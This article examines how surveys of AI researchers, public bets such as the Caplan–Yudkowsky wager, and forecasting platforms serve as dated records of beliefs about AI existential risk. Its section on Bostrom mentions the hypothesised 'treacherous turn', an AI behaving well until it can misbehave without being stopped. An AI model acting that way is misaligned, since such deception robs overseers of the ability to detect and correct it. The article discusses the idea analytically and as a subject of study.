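# Surveys, bets and forecasting questions as dated records of beliefs about AI risk

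## Why surveys, bets and forecasts are used to check earlier AI risk beliefs

Some researchers and writers hold that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed an influential version of the argument in papers and blog posts, mostly between 2005 and 2008. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a fuller version in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Both wrote before the arrival of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn by predicting enormous quantities of human text. Once these models became the leading form of AI, people began to argue about whether those who had warned of catastrophe had expected anything like them and, if not,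 whether they had quietly changed their case.

Critics say that the case for AI risk changed while its conclusion stayed the same. Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025) reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Collier notes that in 2006 Yudkowsky assumed programmers would write an AI by hand, and expected its values to shift suddenly as it improved itself. The 2025 book relies on nearly the opposite fact, that companies grow AI systems through training and so cannot write values into them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make a harsher criticism in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), a post on the site of the AI company Mechanize. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares either reinterpret their old claims or made claims vague enough to fit any observation.

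Defenders see no such retreat. The reply *Contra Collier on IABIED* grants that MIRI talked for years about an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself faster and faster, but denies that the core argument needs one. It also calls this realization one of the most useful things in the new book. A sympathetic reader who works in the field saw the point clearly only in 2025, so outsiders can hardly be blamed for missing it in the older writings. A related dispute, over GPT-4 and human values, began in 2023.

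The field has no canonical text that all defenders of a view accept as its statement, so nobody can settle these disputes by consulting one. Barnett and colleagues complain of this and treat the 2025 book as the nearest thing available. But Collier, who also worries about superintelligent AI, reports that most people in AI safety are much less convinced than MIRI that an uncontrollable intelligence explosion is coming, so a change in Yudkowsky's argument need not be a change in theirs. Some writers announce the change themselves. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) concedes that the classic arguments, about machines with arbitrary and incomprehensible goals, do not fit language models, then discusses other risks.

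### Tracing a change through texts

Tom Adamczewski wrote *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, some years before ChatGPT. Adamczewski tried to trace how written arguments for AI risk had changed, starting with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom focused on the alignment problem (how to give an AI the goals its makers intend), assumed that AI capabilities would at some point jump sharply, and concluded that an existential catastrophe was likely.

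These arguments depend heavily on the assumed jump in AI capability. A single AI can gain a decisive advantage over the whole world only if it is far ahead of every other AI as well as humans. Trial and error fails only if engineers don't get a long series of moderately capable systems to learn from. Bostrom also feared a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave without being stopped. If progress were gradual, weaker systems would presumably try this first and get caught.

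By 2019 other arguments had become prominent. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace still worried about alignment but no longer assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities. In their version, misaligned systems spread through the economy and human values slowly lose influence over the future. Other writers worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition eroding what people care about. Adamczewski found all of these arguments less detailed than the early ones, and found it hard to tell which had persuaded which people.

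LessWrong readers of *A shift in arguments for AI risk* raised two difficulties that closer reading could not resolve. One observed that people who feared misuse surely existed in 2010 and had since become part of the group. On this account, the group's boundaries changed, perhaps without anyone changing their mind. Another objected to the essay's description of people who prioritise AI because they think a sudden jump is "probable". That reader's impression was that many such people put the chance below 50%, some well below, but thought it worth preparing for anyway. The reader suggested that Adamczewski may have meant "plausible". Percentages recorded in 2014 would have made it much easier to tell how likely these people thought a jump was.

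### Refinement and ad hoc rescue

Proof that someone changed their argument would not by itself discredit them, since people ought to revise their arguments when evidence comes in. The change would be damaging if it were an ad hoc rescue, made only to protect the argument from contrary evidence, rather than a refinement, which has an independent reason.

Philosophers of science have found it hard to say when a hypothesis is ad hoc. Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, discusses two standard tests. Karl Popper asked whether scientists could test the new hypothesis on anything besides the evidence that prompted it, and later philosophers asked whether it had any support besides that evidence. Both tests fit poorly with famous cases. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, the astronomers Adams and Le Verrier postulated an unseen planet in 1845–46. Their hypothesis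 saved Newton's theory and had no independent support until observers found Neptune, yet there is no sign that astronomers of the day thought the move improper. Physicists did object to the Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction, a proposal that bodies shrink as they move through the ether, even though it made a further prediction that experimenters could check (and that turned out false). Schindler instead judges an added hypothesis by its coherence, meaning roughly whether the theory itself, or the knowledge around it, gives a reason to believe the hypothesis.

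The argument's shift from hand-written to trained AI is a refinement if facts about training give independent grounds for expecting unintended goals, and a rescue if the only reason to accept the new premise is that it preserves the old conclusion. To tell which it is, we need to know what people believed before the shift and how firmly they believed it.

### The case for numbers

Old quotations are weaker evidence of belief than they look. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the sources of well-known early predictions about AI. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep the advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face service. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted another pioneer, Marvin Minsky, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight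 years, but Minsky vehemently denied having said it. Recollections can also be wrong. A critic of MIRI, commenting under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, described Facebook exchanges with Yudkowsky from around 2016 to 2018. The critic then found the old comments and added a correction in January 2026, saying the recollection had been wrong in important details.

Muehlhauser also collected guesses by the mathematician I. J. Good, which included dates and numbers. In 1959 Good estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 Good guessed 1978 for the explosive development that would follow. By 1970 Good's guess for an "ultraintelligent machine" was 1994, give or take ten years. Readers can see the date moving later, but the thing predicted also changes a little from one guess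 to the next, so a date and a number help most when the wording stays fixed too.

A dated record is a survey answer, bet or forecast whose wording, date and number were fixed before anyone knew the outcome. The psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, explained that commentators seldom leave such records because vagueness protects their reputations when events surprise them. Forecasting tournaments remove that protection by requiring explicit probabilities for well-defined outcomes by a set time. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found the same problem in forecasts that looked ten years or more ahead. Most were too imprecise to judge, lacked a stated confidence, or could not be compared with a simple baseline.

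Exact percentages can carry information that rougher estimates lose, although a common objection is that they are false precision. Mellers, Tetlock, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) tested this objection on 888,328 geopolitical forecasts. When they rounded the forecasts into coarse bins that matched ordinary verbal expressions of likelihood, the forecasts predicted events less well. But the study covered geopolitics, and it does not show that anyone can tell a 4% chance of extinction from a 7% one.

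An extra argument for bets is that people who bet wrongly lose something. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2012) made this argument in *A bet is a tax on bullshit*. Tyler Cowen, also an economist, feared that a duty to bet would be a tax on ideas. Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib that it would tax only people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism.

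### Four kinds of record

In a researcher survey, organisers ask a defined population the same questions, for instance everyone who published at certain conferences. This leaves a record of the wording, the date, the population and the full distribution of answers. However, the people who replied may differ from those who did not, and different wording might have brought different answers. People who are good at building AI may also not be good at predicting it. The earliest such survey that Muehlhauser found dates from 1972. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. Apparently nobody asked how confident they were, so a person who chose "more than 50 years" may still have thought 20 years quite possible.

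A community survey goes to people who work on AI safety or belong to the circles around it. It is the most direct evidence available because these are the people whose earlier beliefs are in dispute. But the sample is usually small, and the respondents are self-selected. The community's shifting boundary, which troubled Adamczewski's readers, is also a problem here. Two surveys five years apart may reach quite different people, and if the answers are anonymous, nobody can compare one person's answers across the two.

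A public bet has named parties, a proposition, a deadline and a stake. Its odds indicate only the minimum chance of winning that each side thinks it has. Suppose A risks $10 against B's $1 that something will not happen. A breaks even if the chance that it won't happen is 10 in 11, about 91%, so A presumably believes the chance is at least that high. B need only think the event is more than about 9% likely, and may still expect to lose. The odds two people accept are also poor evidence of what a community thought.

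On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, many people enter probabilities on the same published question and can revise them later. The site keeps a dated history, so readers can see how a forecast moved when a new model came out. Each question has resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a bet or forecasting question. But the forecasters change over time and may include few experts. Criteria strict enough to settle a question can also miss what people cared about when they asked it.

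### Probabilities, averages and scores

A probability in these records is a degree of belief, so someone who gives an event a 25% chance should think it fair to risk $1 to win $3 on it. For events that might happen at any time, survey organisers often ask for a "50% year", the year by which the respondent thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Someone whose 50% year is 2060 may also think there is a 10% chance of the event happening by 2030.

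The median of a set of answers is the middle one when they are sorted, and the mean is their sum divided by how many there are. If five people put the risk of extinction at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 80%, the median is 5% and the mean is 19.6%. The 80% answer accounts for most of the gap. The spread of the answers matters too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered a question that 1,321 AI researchers had already answered. The models' median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'.

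A single outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* describes a journalist who declared a forecast wrong when a law was upheld, although the forecast had given that outcome a 25% chance. Scoring therefore requires many forecasts, each worded so that someone can later mark it true or false. *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) shows the template that the funder Open Philanthropy used, which consists of a confidence level, a statement and a date. One sample entry gives an 80% chance that a research institute will hire at least two postdocs by 1 July 2022.

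Forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the institute hires and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster's score is the average over all questions. Someone who gives 80% to each of five events, four of which happen, scores (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) ÷ 5 = 0.16. Saying 100% every time would have scored 0.20, and saying 50% every time 0.25. Over many questions, forecasters can expect to score best by stating the probabilities they really believe. A forecast of human extinction cannot be scored in the ordinary way, because nobody would be left to calculate the score if it happened. Forecasters can build a track record only on nearer claims, about what AI will be able to do and when.

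### Conclusions and reasons

Betting records also need to include many bets to be informative. Caplan, who had won 14 out of 14 bets, wrote for Econlib (2017) that one bet shows little but a long run of wins shows a great deal. A commenter replied that 14 wins on one subject would be more impressive than one win on each of 14 subjects. This is a fair concern for anyone who has made only two or three bets about AI.

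One of those wins shows a deeper limit, which is that a bet can settle what happens and still leave the two sides disagreeing about why. Cowen had bet that unemployment in the United States would stay at 5% or above, and lost. As Caplan recounts in Econlib (2016), Cowen then pointed to weak wages and said that Caplan's premise, that labour markets soon return to normal, was still the one to question. Caplan answered that settling a narrow question is progress and no reason to change the subject, and both had a point.

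Two people can give the same estimate of AI risk for different reasons. Suppose they both consider an argument with two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. One person gives these premises 20% and 50%, and the other gives them 80% and 12.5%, so both would write 10% on a survey form. The arrival of language models bears directly on the first premise, so the person who gave it 20% has much more to revise than the person who gave it 80%, even though their recorded answers were identical. Anyone using the records from 2008 onwards therefore has to find out what people expected of language models before seeing them, and whether anyone wrote down their reasons along with the number.

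## Surveys of AI researchers before large language models, 2009 to 2016

Between 2009 and 2016 several groups asked AI researchers when machines would match people. They didn't ask about large language models, which did not exist yet. But two of the surveys included a question about which research approaches would lead to human-level AI, and a third covered when AI would manage 32 particular tasks, some of which language models now do easily. Those answers are the closest early record of what researchers expected about the route AI took.

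### Expected routes to human-level AI

Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, describe a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) held in Washington DC in March 2009. An AGI is roughly a machine that can think about any subject as well as a person can. Eleven respondents came from universities, including six doctoral students, and all but four of the 21 were actively doing AI research. The surveyors asked what kind of software the first AGIs would use. One choice was neural networks, which consist of simple units whose connections a computer adjusts during training. Language models are neural networks. The other choices were probability theory, uncertain logic, evolutionary learning, a large hand-coded store of knowledge, mathematical theory, nonlinear dynamical systems, and an "integrative design" combining several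 of these.

AI Impacts, a research project that studies when human-level AI might arrive, reports in its summary *AGI-09 Survey* that a strong majority of respondents preferred an integrative design. No single technique, including neural networks, had strong support from more than a few respondents, though probability theory had the most.

The same people doubted that money would help much. When the surveyors asked them to imagine $100 billion a year going into AGI research, their estimated dates moved by only a few years (though some saw $1 billion because of a typo). Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers, and several feared that massive funding would slow progress by turning scholars into administrators. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) report in *How long until human-level AI?* that the experts were especially sceptical of concentrating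 the money on a few approaches. AI companies later did almost exactly that, spending enormous sums on larger and larger models of one kind. The respondents seem to have been wrong about funding, at least judging by progress so far.

One participant partly anticipated later developments. The survey included an easier milestone, passing a third-grade school exam, and this person thought that advances in language processing might let a machine pass without being as intelligent as a third-grade child.

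Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, put a similar question to a larger group in 2012 and 2013. They invited participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two AGI conferences, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied. The response rate was 65% among the AGI participants and only 10% among the Greek researchers, so AGI enthusiasts sent 42% of the replies. Respondents could choose any number of approaches that "might contribute the most" to human-level AI.

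| Research approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Architectures that combine several mental functions | 42.0% |
| Algorithms learned from studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems with a body | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Copying a whole brain in software | 29.0% |
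| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
| Unlisted methods that some researcher already knows | 23.7% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| Theory of algorithmic complexity | 20.7% |
| None, ever | 17.8% |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian networks | 2.6% |

Neural networks came fourth, faster hardware fifth and large datasets sixth. Language models depend on all three, but the ranking isn't clear evidence of a good forecast, because the percentages don't show how many people ticked all three. The number could be anywhere from zero to about 35% of respondents. Someone who ticked all three may also have had nothing like text prediction in mind, since the list had no entry for it.

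Müller and Bostrom gave the list little weight. They included it to get respondents thinking about what human-level AI would involve before naming a date, and they described the options as an eclectic mix. They found no relevant link between the approaches people ticked and the dates they gave. Some respondents also seem to have ticked boxes rather casually. Nearly 18% chose "no method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only 4% later said that the chance of human-level AI would never reach 50%.

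Still, the table is evidence that experts took neural networks seriously without seeing them as the obvious favourite. Logic-based systems, perhaps the option closest to the hand-written AI that Collier says Yudkowsky assumed in 2006, got about half as many ticks as neural networks. A third of respondents thought that something not yet invented might be among the most important contributions.

### Early dates and estimates of danger

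Respondents at the AGI-09 conference gave median dates of 2020, 2040 and 2075 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine passing the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation. The surveyors told participants who asked about the test to imagine a one-hour version, because chatbots might be able to game a five-minute one. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011), another small survey, of 35 people at a 2011 conference, reported 2028, 2050 and 2150 for the same probabilities of human-level machine intelligence. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave 2022, 2040 and 2075 for a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person.

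These numbers look alike partly because the surveyors asked similar people. AI Impacts warns that people who attend AGI conferences are probably unusually optimistic about how soon AGI will arrive. At AI@50, a 2006 conference with a broader group of researchers, 41% thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire and told them that even writing it was biased. The two pressed 28 other people who had not replied and got only three more answers, too few to show whether the majority who did not reply disagreed with those who did.

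Estimates of danger also varied by group. When Müller and Bostrom asked about the long-run effect of human-level AI, respondents gave "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" a mean probability of 18%. The mean was 24% among the AGI participants, 8% among the most-cited authors and 6% among the Greek researchers. At AGI-09, four of the 21 respondents put the chance of a bad outcome for humanity above 60%, whether the first AGI came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company.

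### From three answers to one curve

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and four colleagues questioned a larger and better-defined population in the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts repeated in 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning. The invitation did not mention the subject, which made it less likely that only people with strong views would take part. The 352 who answered (21%) had fewer citations and slightly shorter careers on average than those who did not, but neither citations nor career length predicted the dates they gave for AI milestones.

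The surveyors asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term they took from Müller and Bostrom but defined much more strictly. Under their definition, unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to consider whether machines could do this, not whether anyone would adopt them, and to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

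Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. To fill in the years between, the researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that starts at 0% and climbs towards 100%. The curve has one number that sets its shape and another that stretches it over time, and a computer chooses the values that bring it closest to the person's three points. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance within 15 years, 50% within 40 and 90% within 100. A curve with shape 2 and a scale of 24 years fits well:

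F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/24) × e^(−t/24)

Here t is the number of years after the survey and F(t) is the chance that HLMI has arrived by then. The curve passes 10% at 13 years, 50% at 40 and 90% at 93. It also gives a chance of about 20% within 20 years, a figure the person never gave.

The researchers then averaged everyone's curves, year by year. If three people's curves are at 80%, 45% and 10% in 2036, the average for 2036 is 45%. The headline date is the year this average reaches 50%. For HLMI, that was 2061, 45 years after the survey. The average reached 10% after only nine years.

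An average of respondents' probability curves may not resemble a typical respondent's view. The median answer for the date with a 10% chance of HLMI was 15 years away, but a minority who gave very early dates made the averaged curve reach 10% sooner. Forecasts also differed widely between groups. The aggregate 50% date was 30 years away for respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 years away for those who had been undergraduates in North America.

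A gamma curve also has to approach 100% eventually, so it misrepresents anyone who thinks HLMI may never come. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) point out this flaw in *Forecasting AI Progress*, though their own method shares it. They combined the 2016 answers by taking the medians of the shape and scale parameters instead, and got 2058. The choice between these two methods moved the headline date by only three years, far less than the choice of question did.

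### Two framing effects

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its content. Grace and colleagues expected some framing effects and included ways to detect them in their survey. They gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years ("when will there be a 50% chance?"). They gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). A person with a definite view should give answers that fit the same curve of probability over time in either format.

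The two question formats produced different forecasts. When respondents were given a probability and asked for a year, the median answer was a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years. When they were given a number of years and asked for a probability, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 30%. Both figures cover 40 years only because of a typo in the second format, which should have asked about 50 years, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The survey team did not know which format gave better forecasts, so they weighted both equally. Later surveys by AI Impacts and other researchers found the same effect.

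A second effect was much larger. The surveyors first asked some respondents when machines would be able to do four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then asked these respondents to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Finally, they asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

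| | Median years until a 50% chance | Median chance within 20 years | Aggregate 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 40 | 10% | 2061 |
| FAOL (every occupation) | 90 | 0.01% | 2138 |

Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but its aggregate forecast date was 77 years later. Even for the single job of AI researcher, the median estimate for a 50% chance of automation was 50 years, ten years later than the estimate for machines outperforming people at every task.

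The two questions may not have been quite equivalent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) notes that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or may have imagined workers actually being replaced, despite the instructions. Thinking through particular jobs may also have made automation seem harder. The researchers do not know which explanation is right. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves. But the surveyors assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs.

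### How settled the beliefs were

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander thinks most respondents had no clear belief for the survey to record. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), he compares the result to a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported letting "gays" serve in the military than letting "homosexuals" serve. People without a firm opinion make one up when asked, and small changes in wording can change their answer. Many of the AI experts had built vision programs or worked on robot arms and may never have considered when machines would overtake people at everything.

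The respondents' answers only partly support this. When the surveyors asked how much they had thought about the timing of HLMI, a third said little or very little, but 39% said a lot or a great deal. Those who had thought about it a lot had not necessarily settled on a date.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues tested the stability of these forecasts more directly by resurveying people who had answered in 2016. They could match 49 of them to their old answers, and the group's aggregate date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. A 14-year shift in a little over three years suggests that the belief was not fixed, though with so few people the change was not statistically significant. They also asked a new sample of researchers about an easier milestone, machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. That group's date was 2060, almost the same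 as the recalculated 2058 for the stricter definition in 2016. Changing the substance of the question seems to have moved the answers much less than changing its format could, although the two samples were three years apart.

Citing 2061 as the year AI researchers in 2016 expected human-level AI would therefore be a mistake. It is safer to say that, in every version of the question, the median respondent thought it very unlikely within ten years. The median chance given for that period was 1% for HLMI and 0% for FAOL. Among those who gave years instead, the median for a 10% chance was 15 years for HLMI and 50 years for FAOL.

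The 2016 respondents also gave a median 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". There was only one version of this question, so nobody could tell how much a different wording would have changed the answer.

### Grading the language milestones

The 32 narrower tasks are easier to check. Each respondent considered four of them, chosen at random, so 24 to 52 people answered about each one. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could have built a system for it in less than a year. The table lists six tasks involving language or programming, with the answers in both formats, the aggregate date, and the year AI first succeeded, as judged by Alexander in June 2023.

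| Task | 50% date (fixed probabilities) | Chance by 2026 (fixed years) | Aggregate 50% date | First achieved, per Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert, using the internet | 2021 | 50% | 2023 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2023 | 25% | 2026 | 2023 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 50% | 2024 | Not yet |
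| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, using the internet | 2026 | 50% | 2026 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 40% | 2026 | 2022 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms such as sorting | 2026 | 50% | 2024 | 2021 |

Alexander was most impressed by the forecast for the essay task, which experts had apparently predicted to the exact year. Across all 32 tasks, Alexander counted six that experts had expected too early and six too late, and judged their overall view of how fast AI would progress "just right".

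Levermore (2023) had reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier. Levermore estimated that the experts had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and ten were. Their Brier score was 0.21, only modestly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Making every date one and a half times as far away would have worsened the score to 0.27, and making the dates closer by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29. This supports the experts' sense of the overall pace. Levermore's method also rounded their probabilities down, which probably made their score a little worse.

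Grading is partly subjective. Levermore did not think AI had managed the school essay by February 2023, but Alexander judged in June that it had. OpenAI released GPT-4 in between, which may explain the difference. The wording also requires the essay to get past plagiarism detectors, which traditionally look for copied text. A newly written essay should therefore pass, but a teacher who now uses software to detect AI writing might disagree.

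By December 2026 AI systems can do all six tasks. Translation was the only one that both graders had marked as not achieved in 2023. The survey's standard was only the work of someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation, and current models meet it for most kinds of text in the most widely spoken languages. It is hard to say exactly when they first did so, but the aggregate date of 2024 was probably close. The Python task now looks easy, because models routinely write whole programs.

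How well the experts did depends on which of their answers one uses. Both graders used the fixed-probabilities dates, which tend to be earlier. Measured against those dates, AI wrote the essay on time, answered simple factual questions a year late, and was also late at translation. It did three other tasks four or five years early. Measured against the aggregate dates, which include everyone's answers, it did both the essay and the Python task three years early. Among respondents who received the fixed-years version, the median chance of a good AI essay by 2026 was 25%, and it did not reach 50% until 2036. This group did not expect AI to write school essays as early as ChatGPT did, and Alexander's verdict of "exactly right" leaves out their answers.

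### Language early, games and robots late

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall score. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasting at Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2023 on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the experts surveyed in 2016 had been reasonably well calibrated but had tended to underestimate progress in language, including programming, and overestimate progress in games and robotics. Levermore noticed the same pattern.

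The forecasts for physical and game-playing tasks show how far off the predicted order was. Respondents gave even odds that AI would beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds within four years and the best StarCraft players within five. They expected it to fold laundry as well as a shop worker in five and a half. Alexander found that AI had done none of these by June 2023, seven years after the survey. Respondents had predicted a later date for the essay than for any of these tasks. Those given the fixed-years version agreed about the order, giving laundry a 55% chance by 2026 and the essay 25%. One exception to the pattern was poker, where a program called Pluribus beat leading players in 2019, the year by which respondents had given AI even odds of doing so.

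The biggest error may have been in mathematics. When respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, their median date for a 50% chance of AI routinely proving theorems fit for top journals was 2066. AI systems have already settled famous open problems, so the proofs at least have come about forty years early. The milestone also requires the system to come up with the theorems itself, which is harder to judge.

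Researchers did change their minds about language once they saw better systems. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the predicted date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the 2019 one. They suggest that the cause may have been the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, introduced in 2017. The predicted date for human-level machine intelligence hardly moved, so many respondents apparently did not see better writing as a sign that general intelligence was closer.

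AI safety writers can be excused for failing to anticipate language models, because in 2016 researchers who published machine-learning papers also expected robots to fold laundry before AI could write competent school essays. But any argument that depended on developments arriving in that order is still open to criticism.

Grace and colleagues also asked about each task separately, so a respondent who expected AI to write essays in 2023 and Python code in 2026 could have been imagining two unrelated programs. Respondents did not have to say whether a single system trained mainly to predict text would do both. That one system did both was the more surprising development.

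In the 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked how much less progress there would have been over the previous decade with about half as much of various inputs. The earlier question had been about which approaches would lead to human-level AI. The median answer was 50% less for cheaper computing and for better algorithms, 40% less for training data and for funding, and 30% less for researchers' effort. Only 59 to 71 people answered about each input, and they were explaining past progress. Even so, they gave far more credit to computing and funding than the AGI-09 participants had seven years earlier, and companies would soon use both to build large language models.

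## Bets on human extinction, 2008 to 2026

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome and risked nothing by answering. People who bet lose money if they are wrong, but an ordinary bet on human extinction doesn't work, because even someone certain of extinction can't gain from it. Suppose Alice bets Bob $100 that humanity will be extinct by 2030. If she is right, nobody will be left to pay her, and if she is wrong, she owes him $100.

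The solution is for Bob to pay first. Alice takes his money now, keeps it if the world ends, and repays him with interest if it survives. The economist Garett Jones, writing for Econlib (2012), called this an "uninsurance policy". He imagined someone who expects US government bonds to be worthless in a dozen years. That person could take $1 today and promise to repay $2 if wrong, or maybe $4 without collateral (property the lender can seize if the borrower doesn't pay). Over 12 years, those repayments equal about 6% and 12% annual interest. The higher rate compensates the lender for the risk that the pessimist won't pay, which Jones considered the real obstacle.

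LessWrong readers discussed this problem in *[link] Betting on bad futures*. If Alice expects the world to end, she will probably spend everything beforehand, so Bob would be unwise to lend to her. She could offer collateral, but she could also sell it and spend the money without betting. A house is a partial exception, since she can live in it while it secures the debt.

### The 2017 terms

Bryan Caplan, who had never lost a public bet, made a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2017. Caplan paid $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan published the detailed terms, which Yudkowsky wrote.

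Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. Yudkowsky wins only if none are left and an AI outside human control has diverted most of the resources humanity could have used in space to things of little human value. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately destroys the world with an AI they control. If people still seem to be walking around in 2030, Yudkowsky's terms don't let him avoid paying by arguing that they live in a simulation or that an AI is deceiving them. If he dies before then, his main heir takes on the debt, provided the inheritance is worth more than $200, so the bet depends less on whether he himself lives to 2030.

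### What a prepaid bet reveals

Let s be the chance that humans survive until the deadline, and r the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. A pessimist who cares only about expected money compares $100 now with a debt of $200 that comes due with probability s. In 13 years, $100 would grow to $100 × (1 + r)^13. The bet breaks even when that sum equals the expected repayment:

100 × (1 + r)^13 = 200 × s, so s = (1 + r)^13 / 2

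At a real interest rate of 2%, a person who takes the pessimist's side for the money thinks the risk of extinction by 2030 is above about 35%. This minimum falls from 50% at a rate of zero to 17% at 4%. At 5.5%, money doubles in 13 years anyway, so the bet is only a loan. Caplan described the contract as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

Caplan's own estimate of the risk hardly affects whether the bet is good for him. If the $100 would otherwise have stayed in an investment, the bet is better whenever it would pay more than the investment, whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 60%, because Caplan couldn't use either after extinction. He would have been happy to offer the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since nobody could collect in that case either.

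The pessimist's decision to bet may likewise not depend on their belief about extinction. Under Caplan's announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. A bank loan also goes unpaid after extinction, so anyone who can borrow for less than 5.5% above inflation would do better to borrow from a bank than from Caplan, however likely they think extinction is. People who can't borrow at that rate may be short of cash, and they might prefer $100 today to $200 in 2030 even if they don't expect extinction. The 35% figure applies only to someone who discounts future money at the 2% rate and has no cheaper way to borrow.

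Yudkowsky knew about this problem before 2017. He had once proposed a market in apocalypse contracts, and the economist Robin Hanson objected that it would mostly reveal interest rates. In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Fox summarises the objection as the difficulty of separating the factors that set an interest rate, and notes that Yudkowsky had abandoned the idea.

Beliefs about AI may also affect the interest rate. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real interest rates would be high if people expected transformative AI soon, aligned or not, because people who expect to be rich or dead have less reason to save. Long-term real rates are low, which suggests either that such AI is far off or that investors are badly wrong. If most investors came to agree with the pessimist, r would rise, and taking the bet would be weaker evidence of pessimism.

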